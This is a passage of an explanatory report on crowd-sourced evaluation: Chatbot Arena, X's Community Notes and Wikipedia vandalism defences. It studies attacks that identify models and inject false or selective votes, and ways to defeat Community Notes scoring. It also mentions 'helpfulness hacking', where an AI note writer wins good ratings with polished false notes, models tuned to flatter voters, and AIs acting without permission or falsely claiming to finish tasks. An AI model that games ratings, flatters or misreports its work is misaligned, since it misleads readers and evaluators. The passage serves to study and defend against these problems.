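Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by asking Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of the same answers. The students didn't know which model wrote each answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, looking up facts. They agreed with the site's visitors 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

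This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sets of comparisons were between GPT-4-Turbo and a much weaker model. The students preferred GPT-4-Turbo 83% to 89% of the time. If ties were rare, a visitor who always chose GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with the students about that often, which is more often than real visitors did. The check also doesn't show how well visitors can tell apart two models of similar quality, and the top places depend on those comparisons.

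Chiang and colleagues also designed a test for unusual voters:

1. For each vote, calculate p, which measures how common such a vote was among earlier voters who saw the same two models. If a fifth of them chose the second model, another vote for it gets a p of about 0.2.
2. Add up the natural logarithms of all the voter's p values and multiply the total by −2. Surprising votes raise the result.
3. Compare the result with a threshold at five randomly chosen moments in the voter's first 100 votes, so that a cheat can't prepare for the check.

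Fifteen votes, each with a p of 0.2, give a result of 48.3, just over the threshold of 48.0 at the stricter of the researchers' two settings. One or two unusual votes would not be enough to cross it. But the published formula gives every vote for the first model in a pair a p of 1, so it can detect surprising votes in only one direction.

The researchers tried the test on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose input was clearly repetitive or meaningless, such as typing "hi" 100 times. At the stricter setting, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 users with bad input. Those 12 had behaved normally some of the time, as someone trying to avoid detection would.

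### Careless votes

Visitors come to use the models for free, and nothing stops them from clicking on either answer just to see the models' names. To test how much this matters, Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced some of about 55,000 published votes on 64 models with random ones (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024). With 10% random votes, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st.

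Random votes cancel out slowly when a model has few votes and many close rivals. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons. The model that rose five places with 10% random votes had fallen two places with 5%, so much of the movement was probably luck. The experiment shows that places in the middle of a small leaderboard are unreliable, but it is weak evidence about the top of a large one. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless.

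Careless votes are hard to remove because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, none of their scores exceeded 27, and some were negative. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore remove conscientious people too. Zhao and colleagues think it may work better to compare each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, or to ask voters for reasons, though both methods require more than a single click from each visitor.

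### Rigged votes

Anyone who wants to promote a particular model must first recognise it, because the site hides the models' names until after the vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that this is possible with more than 95% accuracy because models write in distinctive ways. They then added false votes to a copy of the leaderboard on their own computers. Their simulated attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared, and otherwise moved on to another prompt.

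| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper's main figure of roughly a thousand votes leaves out most of the attacker's work, because the target model rarely comes up and they have to submit dozens of prompts for every vote.

Min and colleagues made the attack more efficient by also voting in comparisons that didn't include the target model. If the target is just behind a rival, a vote against that rival in any comparison helps the target overtake it. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred false votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Min and colleagues count every comparison the attacker takes part in, so the comparable figure is the tens of thousands of prompts in the table, not the thousand votes. Their method requires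 the attacker to recognise all the models instead of just the target.

The number of false votes needed to rig a leaderboard grows only in proportion to its total votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated attacks on about 100,000 published votes and found that fewer than 2,000 false ones could move many models up two or three places. The site's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. If the same proportion holds there, an equal gain would take about 100,000 false votes. Leaderboards for specialised uses such as coding and search are much closer in size to the one in the experiment.

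Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack that doesn't require the attacker to vote falsely or recognize the models. The attacker asks questions that the target model tends to answer well, then votes honestly. With up to 10,000 extra comparisons in Hungarian, the model Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place. A sudden increase in Hungarian prompts would be easy to notice, but the researchers also raised models by up to 14 places by choosing prompts according to traits such as creativity or the use of mathematics. Giving each group of prompts equal weight would limit the damage if the site could identify the groups.

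None of these researchers tried to change the real rankings. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran a program on the live site that submitted 100 prompts and got past the bot checks. It voted only for ties, to avoid helping any model. This showed that automated voting was possible on a small scale, though a campaign of thousands of votes might have attracted attention. In a note to the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the site's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. But their published test missed about half of even the obvious cases, so a careful attempt could have gone unnoticed.

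### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without an attack, first place on the leaderboard can depend on a handful of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one older release of the site's data, removing only two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

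In both of those votes, the version in second place had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Like surprising ratings in a reward model, these two upsets had an unusually large effect on the scores. The researchers also chose the votes whose removal would have the greatest effect, and removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing.

The result shows that the two versions were practically tied, and that a company could have advertised first place because of two strange votes. It doesn't show that the whole ranking was wrong. In a ranking based on 109,892 basketball games, the same method changed the top team by removing only 17 games.

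Rankings were much more robust in MT-bench, a test in which experts voted on 80 carefully designed questions. The researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%, to upset the ranking. Expert judgment may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and a ranking is harder to upset when the leaders are further apart. Arena's margins of error help readers recognise close contests, though Huang, Shen and colleagues found cases in which a model lost its sole first place after a few votes were removed, even with these margins taken into account.

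### Defences and their cost to honest voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told the site's developers about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on each visitor's activity, and a check for suspicious voters. By the time the paper came out, the developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA. In July 2025 they also improved how they removed repeated prompts and votes in which a model had revealed its identity, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

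Most of these measures make cheating more expensive but not impossible. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that an attack on an undefended site would cost about $440, nearly all of it for learning to recognise the target. If each account could submit 100 prompts, the 45,000 prompts needed to move from second to first place would require 450 accounts. Fake American phone verifications for those accounts, at 26 cents each, would add only $117.

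These defences also affect honest visitors. Some people will stop voting or ask different questions if they have to log in, which would make the votes less representative. A vote limit low enough to stop cheats would also stop enthusiasts, and a CAPTCHA before every vote would annoy voters. The researchers also suggest ignoring prompts that somebody has used before, or giving them less weight, but this would discount honest votes on common questions.

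They also propose publishing slightly wrong scores. A cheat can look like an ordinary voter by following the public ranking whenever the target model is absent. If the published scores contain deliberate errors that only the site knows about, the cheat's votes will repeat those errors. In simulations, larger errors made such voters easier to catch but also put more models in the wrong place in the ranking.

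### Developers who test many versions

A developer can gain an advantage without casting any votes. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

Choosing the best of many scores rewards luck. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of a model whose true score is 1,400, and chance typically moves each measured score by 10 points. The highest of the ten will be about 1,415 on average, and with 27 copies it will be about 1,420. A filter for suspicious voters would not detect this, because all the votes may be honest.

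The two sides disagree about how large this effect is. The critics estimate that testing ten versions could gain a developer around 100 points, according to The Decoder. Arena replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. It also rejected the critics' evidence that identical models had received scores of 1,069 and 1,054, because the margins of error overlapped. The overlap means the difference was probably chance, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained 15 points until further votes corrected it.

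New votes remove the luck, but not the advantage of tuning a model to please voters. Arena argues that a lasting rise in score requires a real improvement, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Whether Arena is right depends on how closely voters' preferences match what makes a model useful.

Llama 4 is a reason for doubt. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made clear that its high-scoring entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The ordinary, downloadable version did much worse when the site tested it. Like the GPT-4o updates that flattered users, the customised version had learned to win approval, and in this case the approval also helped to advertise a different model.

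Singh and colleagues also objected that some companies received far more data than others. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and said it shows the best models more often to improve the service for users. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

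The critics wanted the site to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time, but it has adopted neither proposal. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of late October 2026, still lets developers test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model. However, the site now labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, and it keeps a public list of retired models. If a developer wants a score at launch for a model that isn't yet generally available, it must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

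Developers might also be able to help one model by submitting others. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, adding ten copies of a well-chosen competitor raised a target model by up to 15 places, because the target beat that competitor more easily than its rivals did. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest rise to eight places, but the average rise grew slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

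### The site in late 2026

The research project has become a large business. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million monthly users. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. A high rank is therefore worth more to cheaters than when researchers first tested these attacks, but the larger number of votes also makes the main leaderboard harder to manipulate.

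Outsiders cannot easily judge the current safeguards. Arena invites people in its *FAQ* to submit as many votes as they like, and the October policy doesn't mention logins or limits on voting. Arena may still have both and be withholding the details from cheats. Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified logins and a rule against viewing many comparisons without voting, which would hinder attackers who wait for their target to appear.

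Since July 2026 the site has also offered immediate scores for new models that people haven't voted on yet. Its AutoEval system has the new model answer a real prompt that already has an answer, then uses a reward model to predict which of the two answers people would prefer. Arena trained this reward model on earlier votes and combines its predictions with human votes on the other models. A bias in the old votes, or a successful attack on them, could therefore affect the scores of models that no human voter has seen.

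The site has also begun to measure things that voters often miss. In July it introduced a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. Arena's *Product Changelog* dates a further ranking, the Alignment Index, to 8 October. The index covers faults such as acting without permission and falsely claiming to have finished a task, which a visitor comparing two confident answers may be unable to detect.

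## Community Notes: ratings that must agree across opposing groups

Chatbot Arena gives every vote the same weight, so a big enough group of fans can push its favourite up the leaderboard. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is harder for one group to sway. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. AI programs have also written notes since September 2025, and X has trained one of them on the volunteers' ratings.

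The system started in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that a well-organised group could exploit. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the scoring model that replaced it. Meta now follows the same principle on its own platforms, according to its *Community Notes* page.

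### How X scores a note

The model turns ratings into numbers: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)

The rater term is higher for lenient raters. Raters and notes each have a position on a scale that runs from negative to positive. The product of a rater's position and a note's position raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note term accounts for the support that the other terms don't explain.

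Training adjusts all the numbers until the formula fits the existing ratings as well as possible, so people who rate notes alike end up close together on the scale. No one labels raters as left-wing or right-wing, but according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the scale on X mostly corresponds to political orientation.

A note's status depends only on its note term. In the published version, a note with a term of at least 0.40 appeared on the site, and one with a term of −0.08 or less counted as not helpful. Notes in between needed more ratings. Training penalises large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy on the note term as on the positions, so the positions account for a note's support wherever shared viewpoints can explain it.

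Suppose every rater is at either +0.6 or −0.6, all rater terms are 0, and the overall average is 0.17, about its value on X. (The penalties keep it well below the real average.) Two notes get these ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +0.6 | 90, all "helpful" | 6, of whom 5 "helpful" |
| Raters at −0.6 | 10, all "not helpful" | 6, of whom 5 "helpful" |
| Share of "helpful" ratings | 90% | 83% |
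| Note term | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Without the penalties, two equations give note A's term:

- For its supporters, 1 = 0.17 + note term + 0.6 × note's position.
- For its opponents, 0 = 0.17 + note term − 0.6 × note's position.

Adding them gives 1 = 0.34 + 2 × note term, so the note term is 0.33. The note's position is 0.83, far to one side. For note B, both sides' ratings average 0.83, so its position is 0 and its note term is 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66. The penalties then lower the two note terms to the figures in the table.

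Under the old 84% rule, note A would have passed and note B would have failed. Another 900 supporters at +0.6 would raise note A's share of helpful ratings to 99% but slightly lower its note term, to 0.29. The main advantage over a majority vote is that recruiting more people from one side hardly matters, because the model already predicts that they will like the note.

After the first round of scoring, the model drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than about two thirds of the time, then scores the notes again. In the pilot, this filter and similar ones removed roughly half of the raters.

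Wojcik and colleagues tested the model in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. This comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because Twitter used the same survey to choose the model from several candidates. In a later survey, the model's figure was 26%, though that survey also included notes too weak for Twitter to show. The clearest gain was among Republicans, who found the model's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than those from simpler methods, compared with about 3 points for Democrats.

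### Accurate notes, but few and late

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found that 97% of the notes it examined were entirely accurate. The study covered only that subject, which has plenty of authoritative sources. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that reposts of a misleading post drop by 46% once it has a note.

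Most notes never appear. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, X was showing 7.9%, according to Selvam and colleagues. Another 4.0% had the status "not helpful", and the remaining 88.1% still needed more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of notes that succeed fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. A low share isn't necessarily a failure, since many notes are wrong or unnecessary, but volunteers whose notes never appear are less likely to keep contributing.

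The notes that do appear often come too late to reach most readers. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours before a post gets its first helpful note. By about that time, a post has typically reached 80% of its audience, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). For health-related posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before someone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before the note gets a verdict, so speeding up the writing could save more time than speeding up the rating.

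### True notes that one side rejects

The model uses only ratings and does not check whether a note is true. If note A in the example is true and 10 people on one side refuse to accept it, the note gets the same score as a false note with the same ratings. Truong and colleagues cite a study which found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never had that note shown to users.

They also ran X's published code on simulated raters, which let them decide in advance which notes were truly helpful. Even when every rater was honest, the code usually left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller simulation where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. The simulations differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a shortage of ratings causes many of the misses.

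Some true notes may fail because the post is hard to refute in a few sentences. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) finds that when a claim is difficult to check, raters are slightly more likely to complain that a note misses key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect or biased. Community Notes may therefore be less likely to correct a vague or complicated falsehood than a simple one.

### Blocking notes and faking agreement

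A rule that requires both sides to agree gives each side a veto. Note B got 10 helpful ratings out of 12. If six more raters at −0.6 rated it unhelpful, its note term would fall to 0.38 and X would no longer show it.

Truong and colleagues simulated this kind of sabotage with 10,750 raters, some of whom gave bad ratings to every good note with a particular political slant. Saboteurs could keep 90% of those notes unpublished if they made up between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were and which notes those raters chose to rate. Notes with the opposite slant were still published as before. The filter for unreliable raters failed because it judged raters against the consensus, which the saboteurs were numerous enough to change.

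Five percent of the raters in X's data is about 58,000 people, far more than most troll campaigns could recruit. But volunteers choose which notes to rate, so a much smaller group could make up 5% of the raters on the notes it wants to block. Rating is also concentrated, with the busiest 10% of raters supplying 61.5% of all ratings, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). However, the simulation left out several of X's extra safeguards.

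On X, some notes appear and later disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that these notes are more polarised than those that stay up, and that their scores would be considerably higher without ratings from people with dissimilar views. The ratings can't show whether those people were sabotaging the notes or honestly found them unfair.

Attackers might also fake agreement. The model infers people's positions from their past ratings, so one person could run accounts that pose as members of opposing groups and then use them to support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, simulated this attack with real data from X. Among notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7% needed fewer than 10 such ratings to pass the threshold. Among all notes that hadn't yet passed it, the share was as high as 31.6%, but this includes good notes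 that were only just short. No note that raters had clearly rejected could pass with fewer than 10 of these ratings.

The simulation tested only the core model. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, rechecks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. During the research, X added a check in which it invites some contributors to rate particular notes, recalculates each note's score from the invited ratings alone, and holds the note back if the new score differs too much from the original. Attackers can't choose whom X invites, so if X invited a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, and X wouldn't have to work out which accounts were fake.

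In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out another weakness, which is that the model gives careful and careless raters the same influence once it has accounted for ideology. They propose a version that also accounts for rater quality, which they hope will need fewer ratings and be harder to manipulate.

### AI writers

X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. These programs receive lists of posts that users have questioned, and propose notes that X labels as AI-generated. Only people can rate the notes. A new AI writer must pass automated quality checks before its notes go to raters. X then sets its daily limit using a score, which is the number of its notes with the status "helpful" minus the number with the status "not helpful", divided by its total number of notes. A score of 10% allows 50 notes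 a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

AI writers soon produced many of the notes readers see. An early count in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the visible notes each day. By May 2026, Indicator reported that eight bots were writing half of all notes, and warned that a few hobbyists and researchers now held power meant for a whole community. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program.

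The number of notes X shows each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had only AI-written notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that nobody would have written one anyway, or that some volunteers had given up competing with a faster program.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) gives the most careful comparison of AI and human notes. The researchers' own AI writer posted 1,614 notes on X over three months, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13.07% of the AI's notes and 18.02% of the human ones. But the AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so people had often written first, and late notes attract fewer ratings. The AI's notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the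 human notes.

To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Raters thought the AI cited better sources and used more neutral language. In one of their models, the AI's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among raters in the political middle but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

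The AI's typical mistake was correcting posts that didn't need correction. It often took jokes, satire or opinions literally. On posts with both kinds of note, critical raters chose "note not needed" for 36.6% of the AI's notes, on average, and for 25.7% of the human ones.

In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes. The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI-written notes and 9.0% of human ones. One reason is that the median number of raters was five, too few for most notes to succeed. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first draft came back for the second. Volunteers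 also used 4.8% of their suggestions to object to the use of AI.

### Training a writer on the community's ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, had proposed going further and using the ratings to train AI writers. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work much like the training of InstructGPT, but with a different reward:

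1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how various kinds of people would rate a new note.
2. The system uses these predicted ratings to calculate the note term that the new note would probably get.
3. Training makes the AI more likely to write notes with a high predicted note term.

In the earlier example, a reward for average approval would score note A higher, with 0.90 against 0.83 for note B. The community reward would reverse that order, with 0.58 for note B and 0.30 for note A. An AI trained on the community reward therefore earns less by pleasing the larger side.

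But the AI can still learn to write false notes that both sides rate well. Li and colleagues, who include members of X's team, call this "helpfulness hacking", a form of reward hacking in which the AI writes polished, neutral-sounding notes that win good ratings without being accurate. They expect the danger to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. Their proposed remedies include AI tools that would generate arguments for and against a note to help raters judge it.

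They also warn that AI writers could settle into one bland, inoffensive style, discourage human writers, and produce more notes than people can rate. To counter the blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach. They want only humans to rate notes, which requires X to verify that each rating account belongs to a different real person.

X has put part of this into practice. The Community Writer uses two versions of Grok, the company's language model, one of them trained on data about which notes people found helpful. Another model, trained on similar data, rejects drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. The system also tracks ratings as they come in and can delete a failing note after as few as three.

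This seems to have eased the pressure on raters. In June 2026 the Community Writer accounted for 52% of the notes X showed, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. It is efficient partly because it avoids posts on which a note is unlikely to win agreement. In the largest list of posts, its filter dropped about a quarter of those on which a person had written a successful note. If other AI writers also avoided such posts, misleading posts about divisive subjects could get fewer notes.

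It is unclear how much the training itself helped, because Miller, Baxter and colleagues evaluated the system as a whole and didn't compare the two versions of Grok. They also measured success by raters' verdicts, without independently checking whether the notes were true. This test can't detect helpfulness hacking, since a false note that fooled people on both sides would count as a success.

Using the ratings for training gives attackers another reason to manipulate them. A false note that gets past the scoring model could mislead the readers of one post. If X then trains on the result, or gives it to the Community Writer as an example of a helpful note, the same false ratings could affect notes on other posts.

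## Wikipedia: how volunteers find and undo bad edits

Almost anyone's edit to Wikipedia appears straight away and other people then decide whether it stays, whereas Community Notes hides a note until people who usually disagree have approved it. In 2025 the English edition received about 4.5 million edits a month, not counting those by bots, according to *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. Volunteers do nearly all the editing and checking. They are good at removing obvious vandalism but have more trouble with falsehoods that read like ordinary encyclopedia text, which chatbots can now produce in any quantity.

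### One bad edit

Suppose a visitor opens the biography of a small-town mayor and adds that she once went to prison for fraud, which is untrue.

The first check happens before Wikipedia saves the edit. Volunteers write edit filters, which are rules that look for patterns such as a known slur or a new user deleting most of a page. *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on these filters, describes how a filter can refuse an edit outright and how the editor can then report the refusal as a mistake. The sentence about the mayor contains no suspicious words, so it gets through.

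A bot called ClueBot NG scores the edit within seconds. It would probably revert a string of insults, but it may miss a well-written false sentence about a conviction, because that looks much like the rest of the article.

Volunteers called patrollers watch recent edits next. Their tools include Huggle, a program that helps them find and revert bad edits quickly, according to PEN America. Wikipedia can also highlight edits that a model considers suspicious. An older help page, MediaWiki's *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, reports that the broadest of these filters caught about 82% of problem edits on English Wikipedia, but only about 15% of the edits it flagged were problems. If 5% of a million edits were bad, it would flag about 273,000 edits to find 41,000 bad ones. Patrollers can tolerate this many false alarms because the filter only highlights edits, and a person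 decides whether to revert them.

A patroller who notices the claim about the mayor will probably remove it, since it accuses a living person of a crime and cites no source. If every patroller misses it, someone who has the article on their *watchlist*, a personal list of pages whose changes they follow, may still notice it. That person may take days to look but is more likely than a patroller to know that the mayor was never in court. If the mayor is obscure, the article may not be on anyone's watchlist.

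If the visitor keeps putting the claim back, editors can't just keep reverting it, because Wikipedia has a rule against reversing another user's edits on an article more than three times in 24 hours. *The Lives of Bots* (2018) describes a bot that reports violations to administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers. An administrator can block the visitor or protect the page so that new users can't edit it.

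Editors discuss honest disagreements on the article's public talk page. In July 2022 editors fought over the definition of a recession, and commentators accused them of taking the American government's side. According to Wikipedia's list of edit wars, administrators stopped new users from editing the page, and the editors then agreed to explain that scholars define the word in different ways.

### Why ClueBot NG lets most vandalism through

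ClueBot NG learned from edits that people had labelled as vandalism or not. It scores each new edit and reverts those above a threshold. Its operators set the threshold by deciding what share of good edits they will let it revert by mistake. According to their published figures, it catches about 40% of vandalism when that share is 0.1%, the setting they chose, and about 55% when it is 0.25%.

The table shows what each setting would do with a million edits, of which 50,000 are vandalism.

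| Good edits it may misjudge | Vandalism reverted | Good edits reverted | Share of reverts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 950 | 4.5% |
| 0.25% | 27,500 | 2,375 | 7.9% |

The looser setting catches another 7,500 bad edits but also reverts another 1,425 good ones, or about one good edit for every five bad ones. The stricter setting reverts one good edit for every 21 bad ones. English Wikipedia had about 700,000 edits to existing articles in the last week of January 2026, so the looser setting would have wrongly reverted roughly 1,000 more edits that week.

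The example also overstates the accuracy of the bot's reverts. MediaWiki's help page puts problem edits at fewer than 5 in 100, including honest mistakes as well as vandalism. If only 2% of edits were vandalism, the stricter setting would revert 8,000 bad edits and 980 good ones, so 11% of its reverts would be wrong.

Wrongly accusing a newcomer of vandalism can do more lasting harm than missing an insult, because a patroller or reader can still remove the insult, while the newcomer may never come back. On Wikipedia's ClueBot NG trial page, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one wrongly accused user complained that the warning was harsh and didn't make clear that they could undo the bot's revert. They also worried that trying again would make the bot more suspicious of them. In another case on the page, the bot mistook a colour code for vandalism.

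Even at 40%, the bot greatly speeds up the reverting of bad edits. It broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that the time to revert edits almost doubled during these outages, although people eventually dealt with the edits the bot would have caught.

### Automoderator and the revert-risk models

Only a few language editions have volunteers who maintain a bot like ClueBot NG, so the Wikimedia Foundation has built Automoderator, which any edition can request. The Foundation's *Moderator Tools/Automoderator* explains that Automoderator scores every edit to an article by how likely somebody is to revert it, then reverts those above a threshold that local administrators choose. Some edits are exempt, such as those that undo the editor's own work.

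The scores come from revert-risk models, which learned from past reverts. One version covers 47 languages, and the Wikimedia Foundation has another that works in any language. Editors trained these models without meaning to, much as chatbot users supply implicit feedback. The models therefore learn what editors tend to revert, which isn't always what is wrong. If the editors of some edition habitually removed accurate statements they disliked, a model trained on their reverts could learn to give similar statements high risk scores.

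A threshold that works on one edition may work badly on another. Using data from the Indonesian Wikipedia, the foundation had estimated that with a threshold of 0.87, about 1% of Automoderator's reverts would be mistakes. ClueBot NG's 0.1% error rate is a different measure, the share of good edits that it reverts. In early 2026 an analyst tried the 0.87 threshold on 4,508 edits from one week on the Simple English Wikipedia. Automoderator would have caught 87.5% of the edits that the existing bot had reverted. It would have reverted about 580 edits altogether, or 12.9% of the sample.

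But people and bots together had reverted only 509 edits that week, so at least one in eight of the edits Automoderator would have reverted were ones that everybody else had left alone. A colleague at the foundation thought it unlikely that the editors had missed a lot of bad edits, and concluded that the threshold probably didn't suit this edition.

The Romanian edition already used the same model with a stricter threshold of 0.95. Other people had overturned 1.7% of bot reverts there, but a volunteer had said the error rate was much higher than 1%. The volunteer could be right, because the 1.7% leaves out mistakes nobody noticed.

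Developers are also applying language models to Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, which stores facts as structured data. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Pintscher and colleagues, 2025) converts every change into text so that a single multilingual model can assess them all, and reports that this works better than the system then in use.

### What stays up

Crude vandalism rarely lasts long. In 2004, years before ClueBot NG, Fernanda Viégas and colleagues found that half of all mass deletions survived for less than three minutes. But plausible falsehoods can last for years. In 2007 somebody wrote an article about the "Bicholim conflict", a war between Portugal and the Maratha Empire that never took place. Reviewers rated it a "good article", and nobody exposed it until 2012. An article about Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god, lasted for more than nine years. Few people look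 up a war or a god that nobody has heard of, so few can object. Similarly, honest users don't rate a chatbot's answers about an animal that an attacker has made up.

Political pages have plenty of readers but also attract subtler edits. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) examines edits to American politicians' pages during the 2024 presidential campaign. Editing increased sharply around major events, and Donald Trump's page attracted especially many edits of the kind that people tend to revert. Editors quickly undid the edits that a revert-risk model scored as riskiest, but bad edits with lower scores could stay for a long time.

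The researchers also read more than 1,700 edits and classed about 1% as overt misinformation. Most of these involved slanted wording rather than false facts. About 17 edits is a small basis for a general conclusion, but slanted wording plausibly survives better than false facts, because checking a source can expose a wrong date more easily than a loaded adjective.

Organised groups are harder to deal with than individuals. In 2015 English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts that belonged to a single paid-editing operation, some of which had demanded money from businesses to protect articles about them. Wikipedians call multiple accounts run by one person *sockpuppets*, and catch them by comparing technical data and editing habits. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) reports that interviews with experienced editors for *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) produced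 no evidence of a state-sponsored operation in English articles about the war in Ukraine, though the editors had seen plenty of disruption by partisans of both sides. State propaganda may be less common than people fear, or it may be better hidden, since a competent operation would try not to leave evidence that editors could find.

All these defences depend on honest administrators. A group of nationalists held administrator powers on the Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade and used them against people who disagreed. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) describes similar complaints about the Azerbaijani edition, where administrators abused their power to block people, used sockpuppets and made decisions in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups. An appeal to the wider Wikimedia community led to one administrator's removal in 2019, but the official who reported this thought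 the deeper problems remained. Small editions are especially vulnerable because a few people can outnumber everyone else.

### Articles written by chatbots

Vandals used to have to choose between making many bad edits and making plausible ones, but with chatbots they can do both. Many of the people who paste chatbot output into Wikipedia mean well, though.

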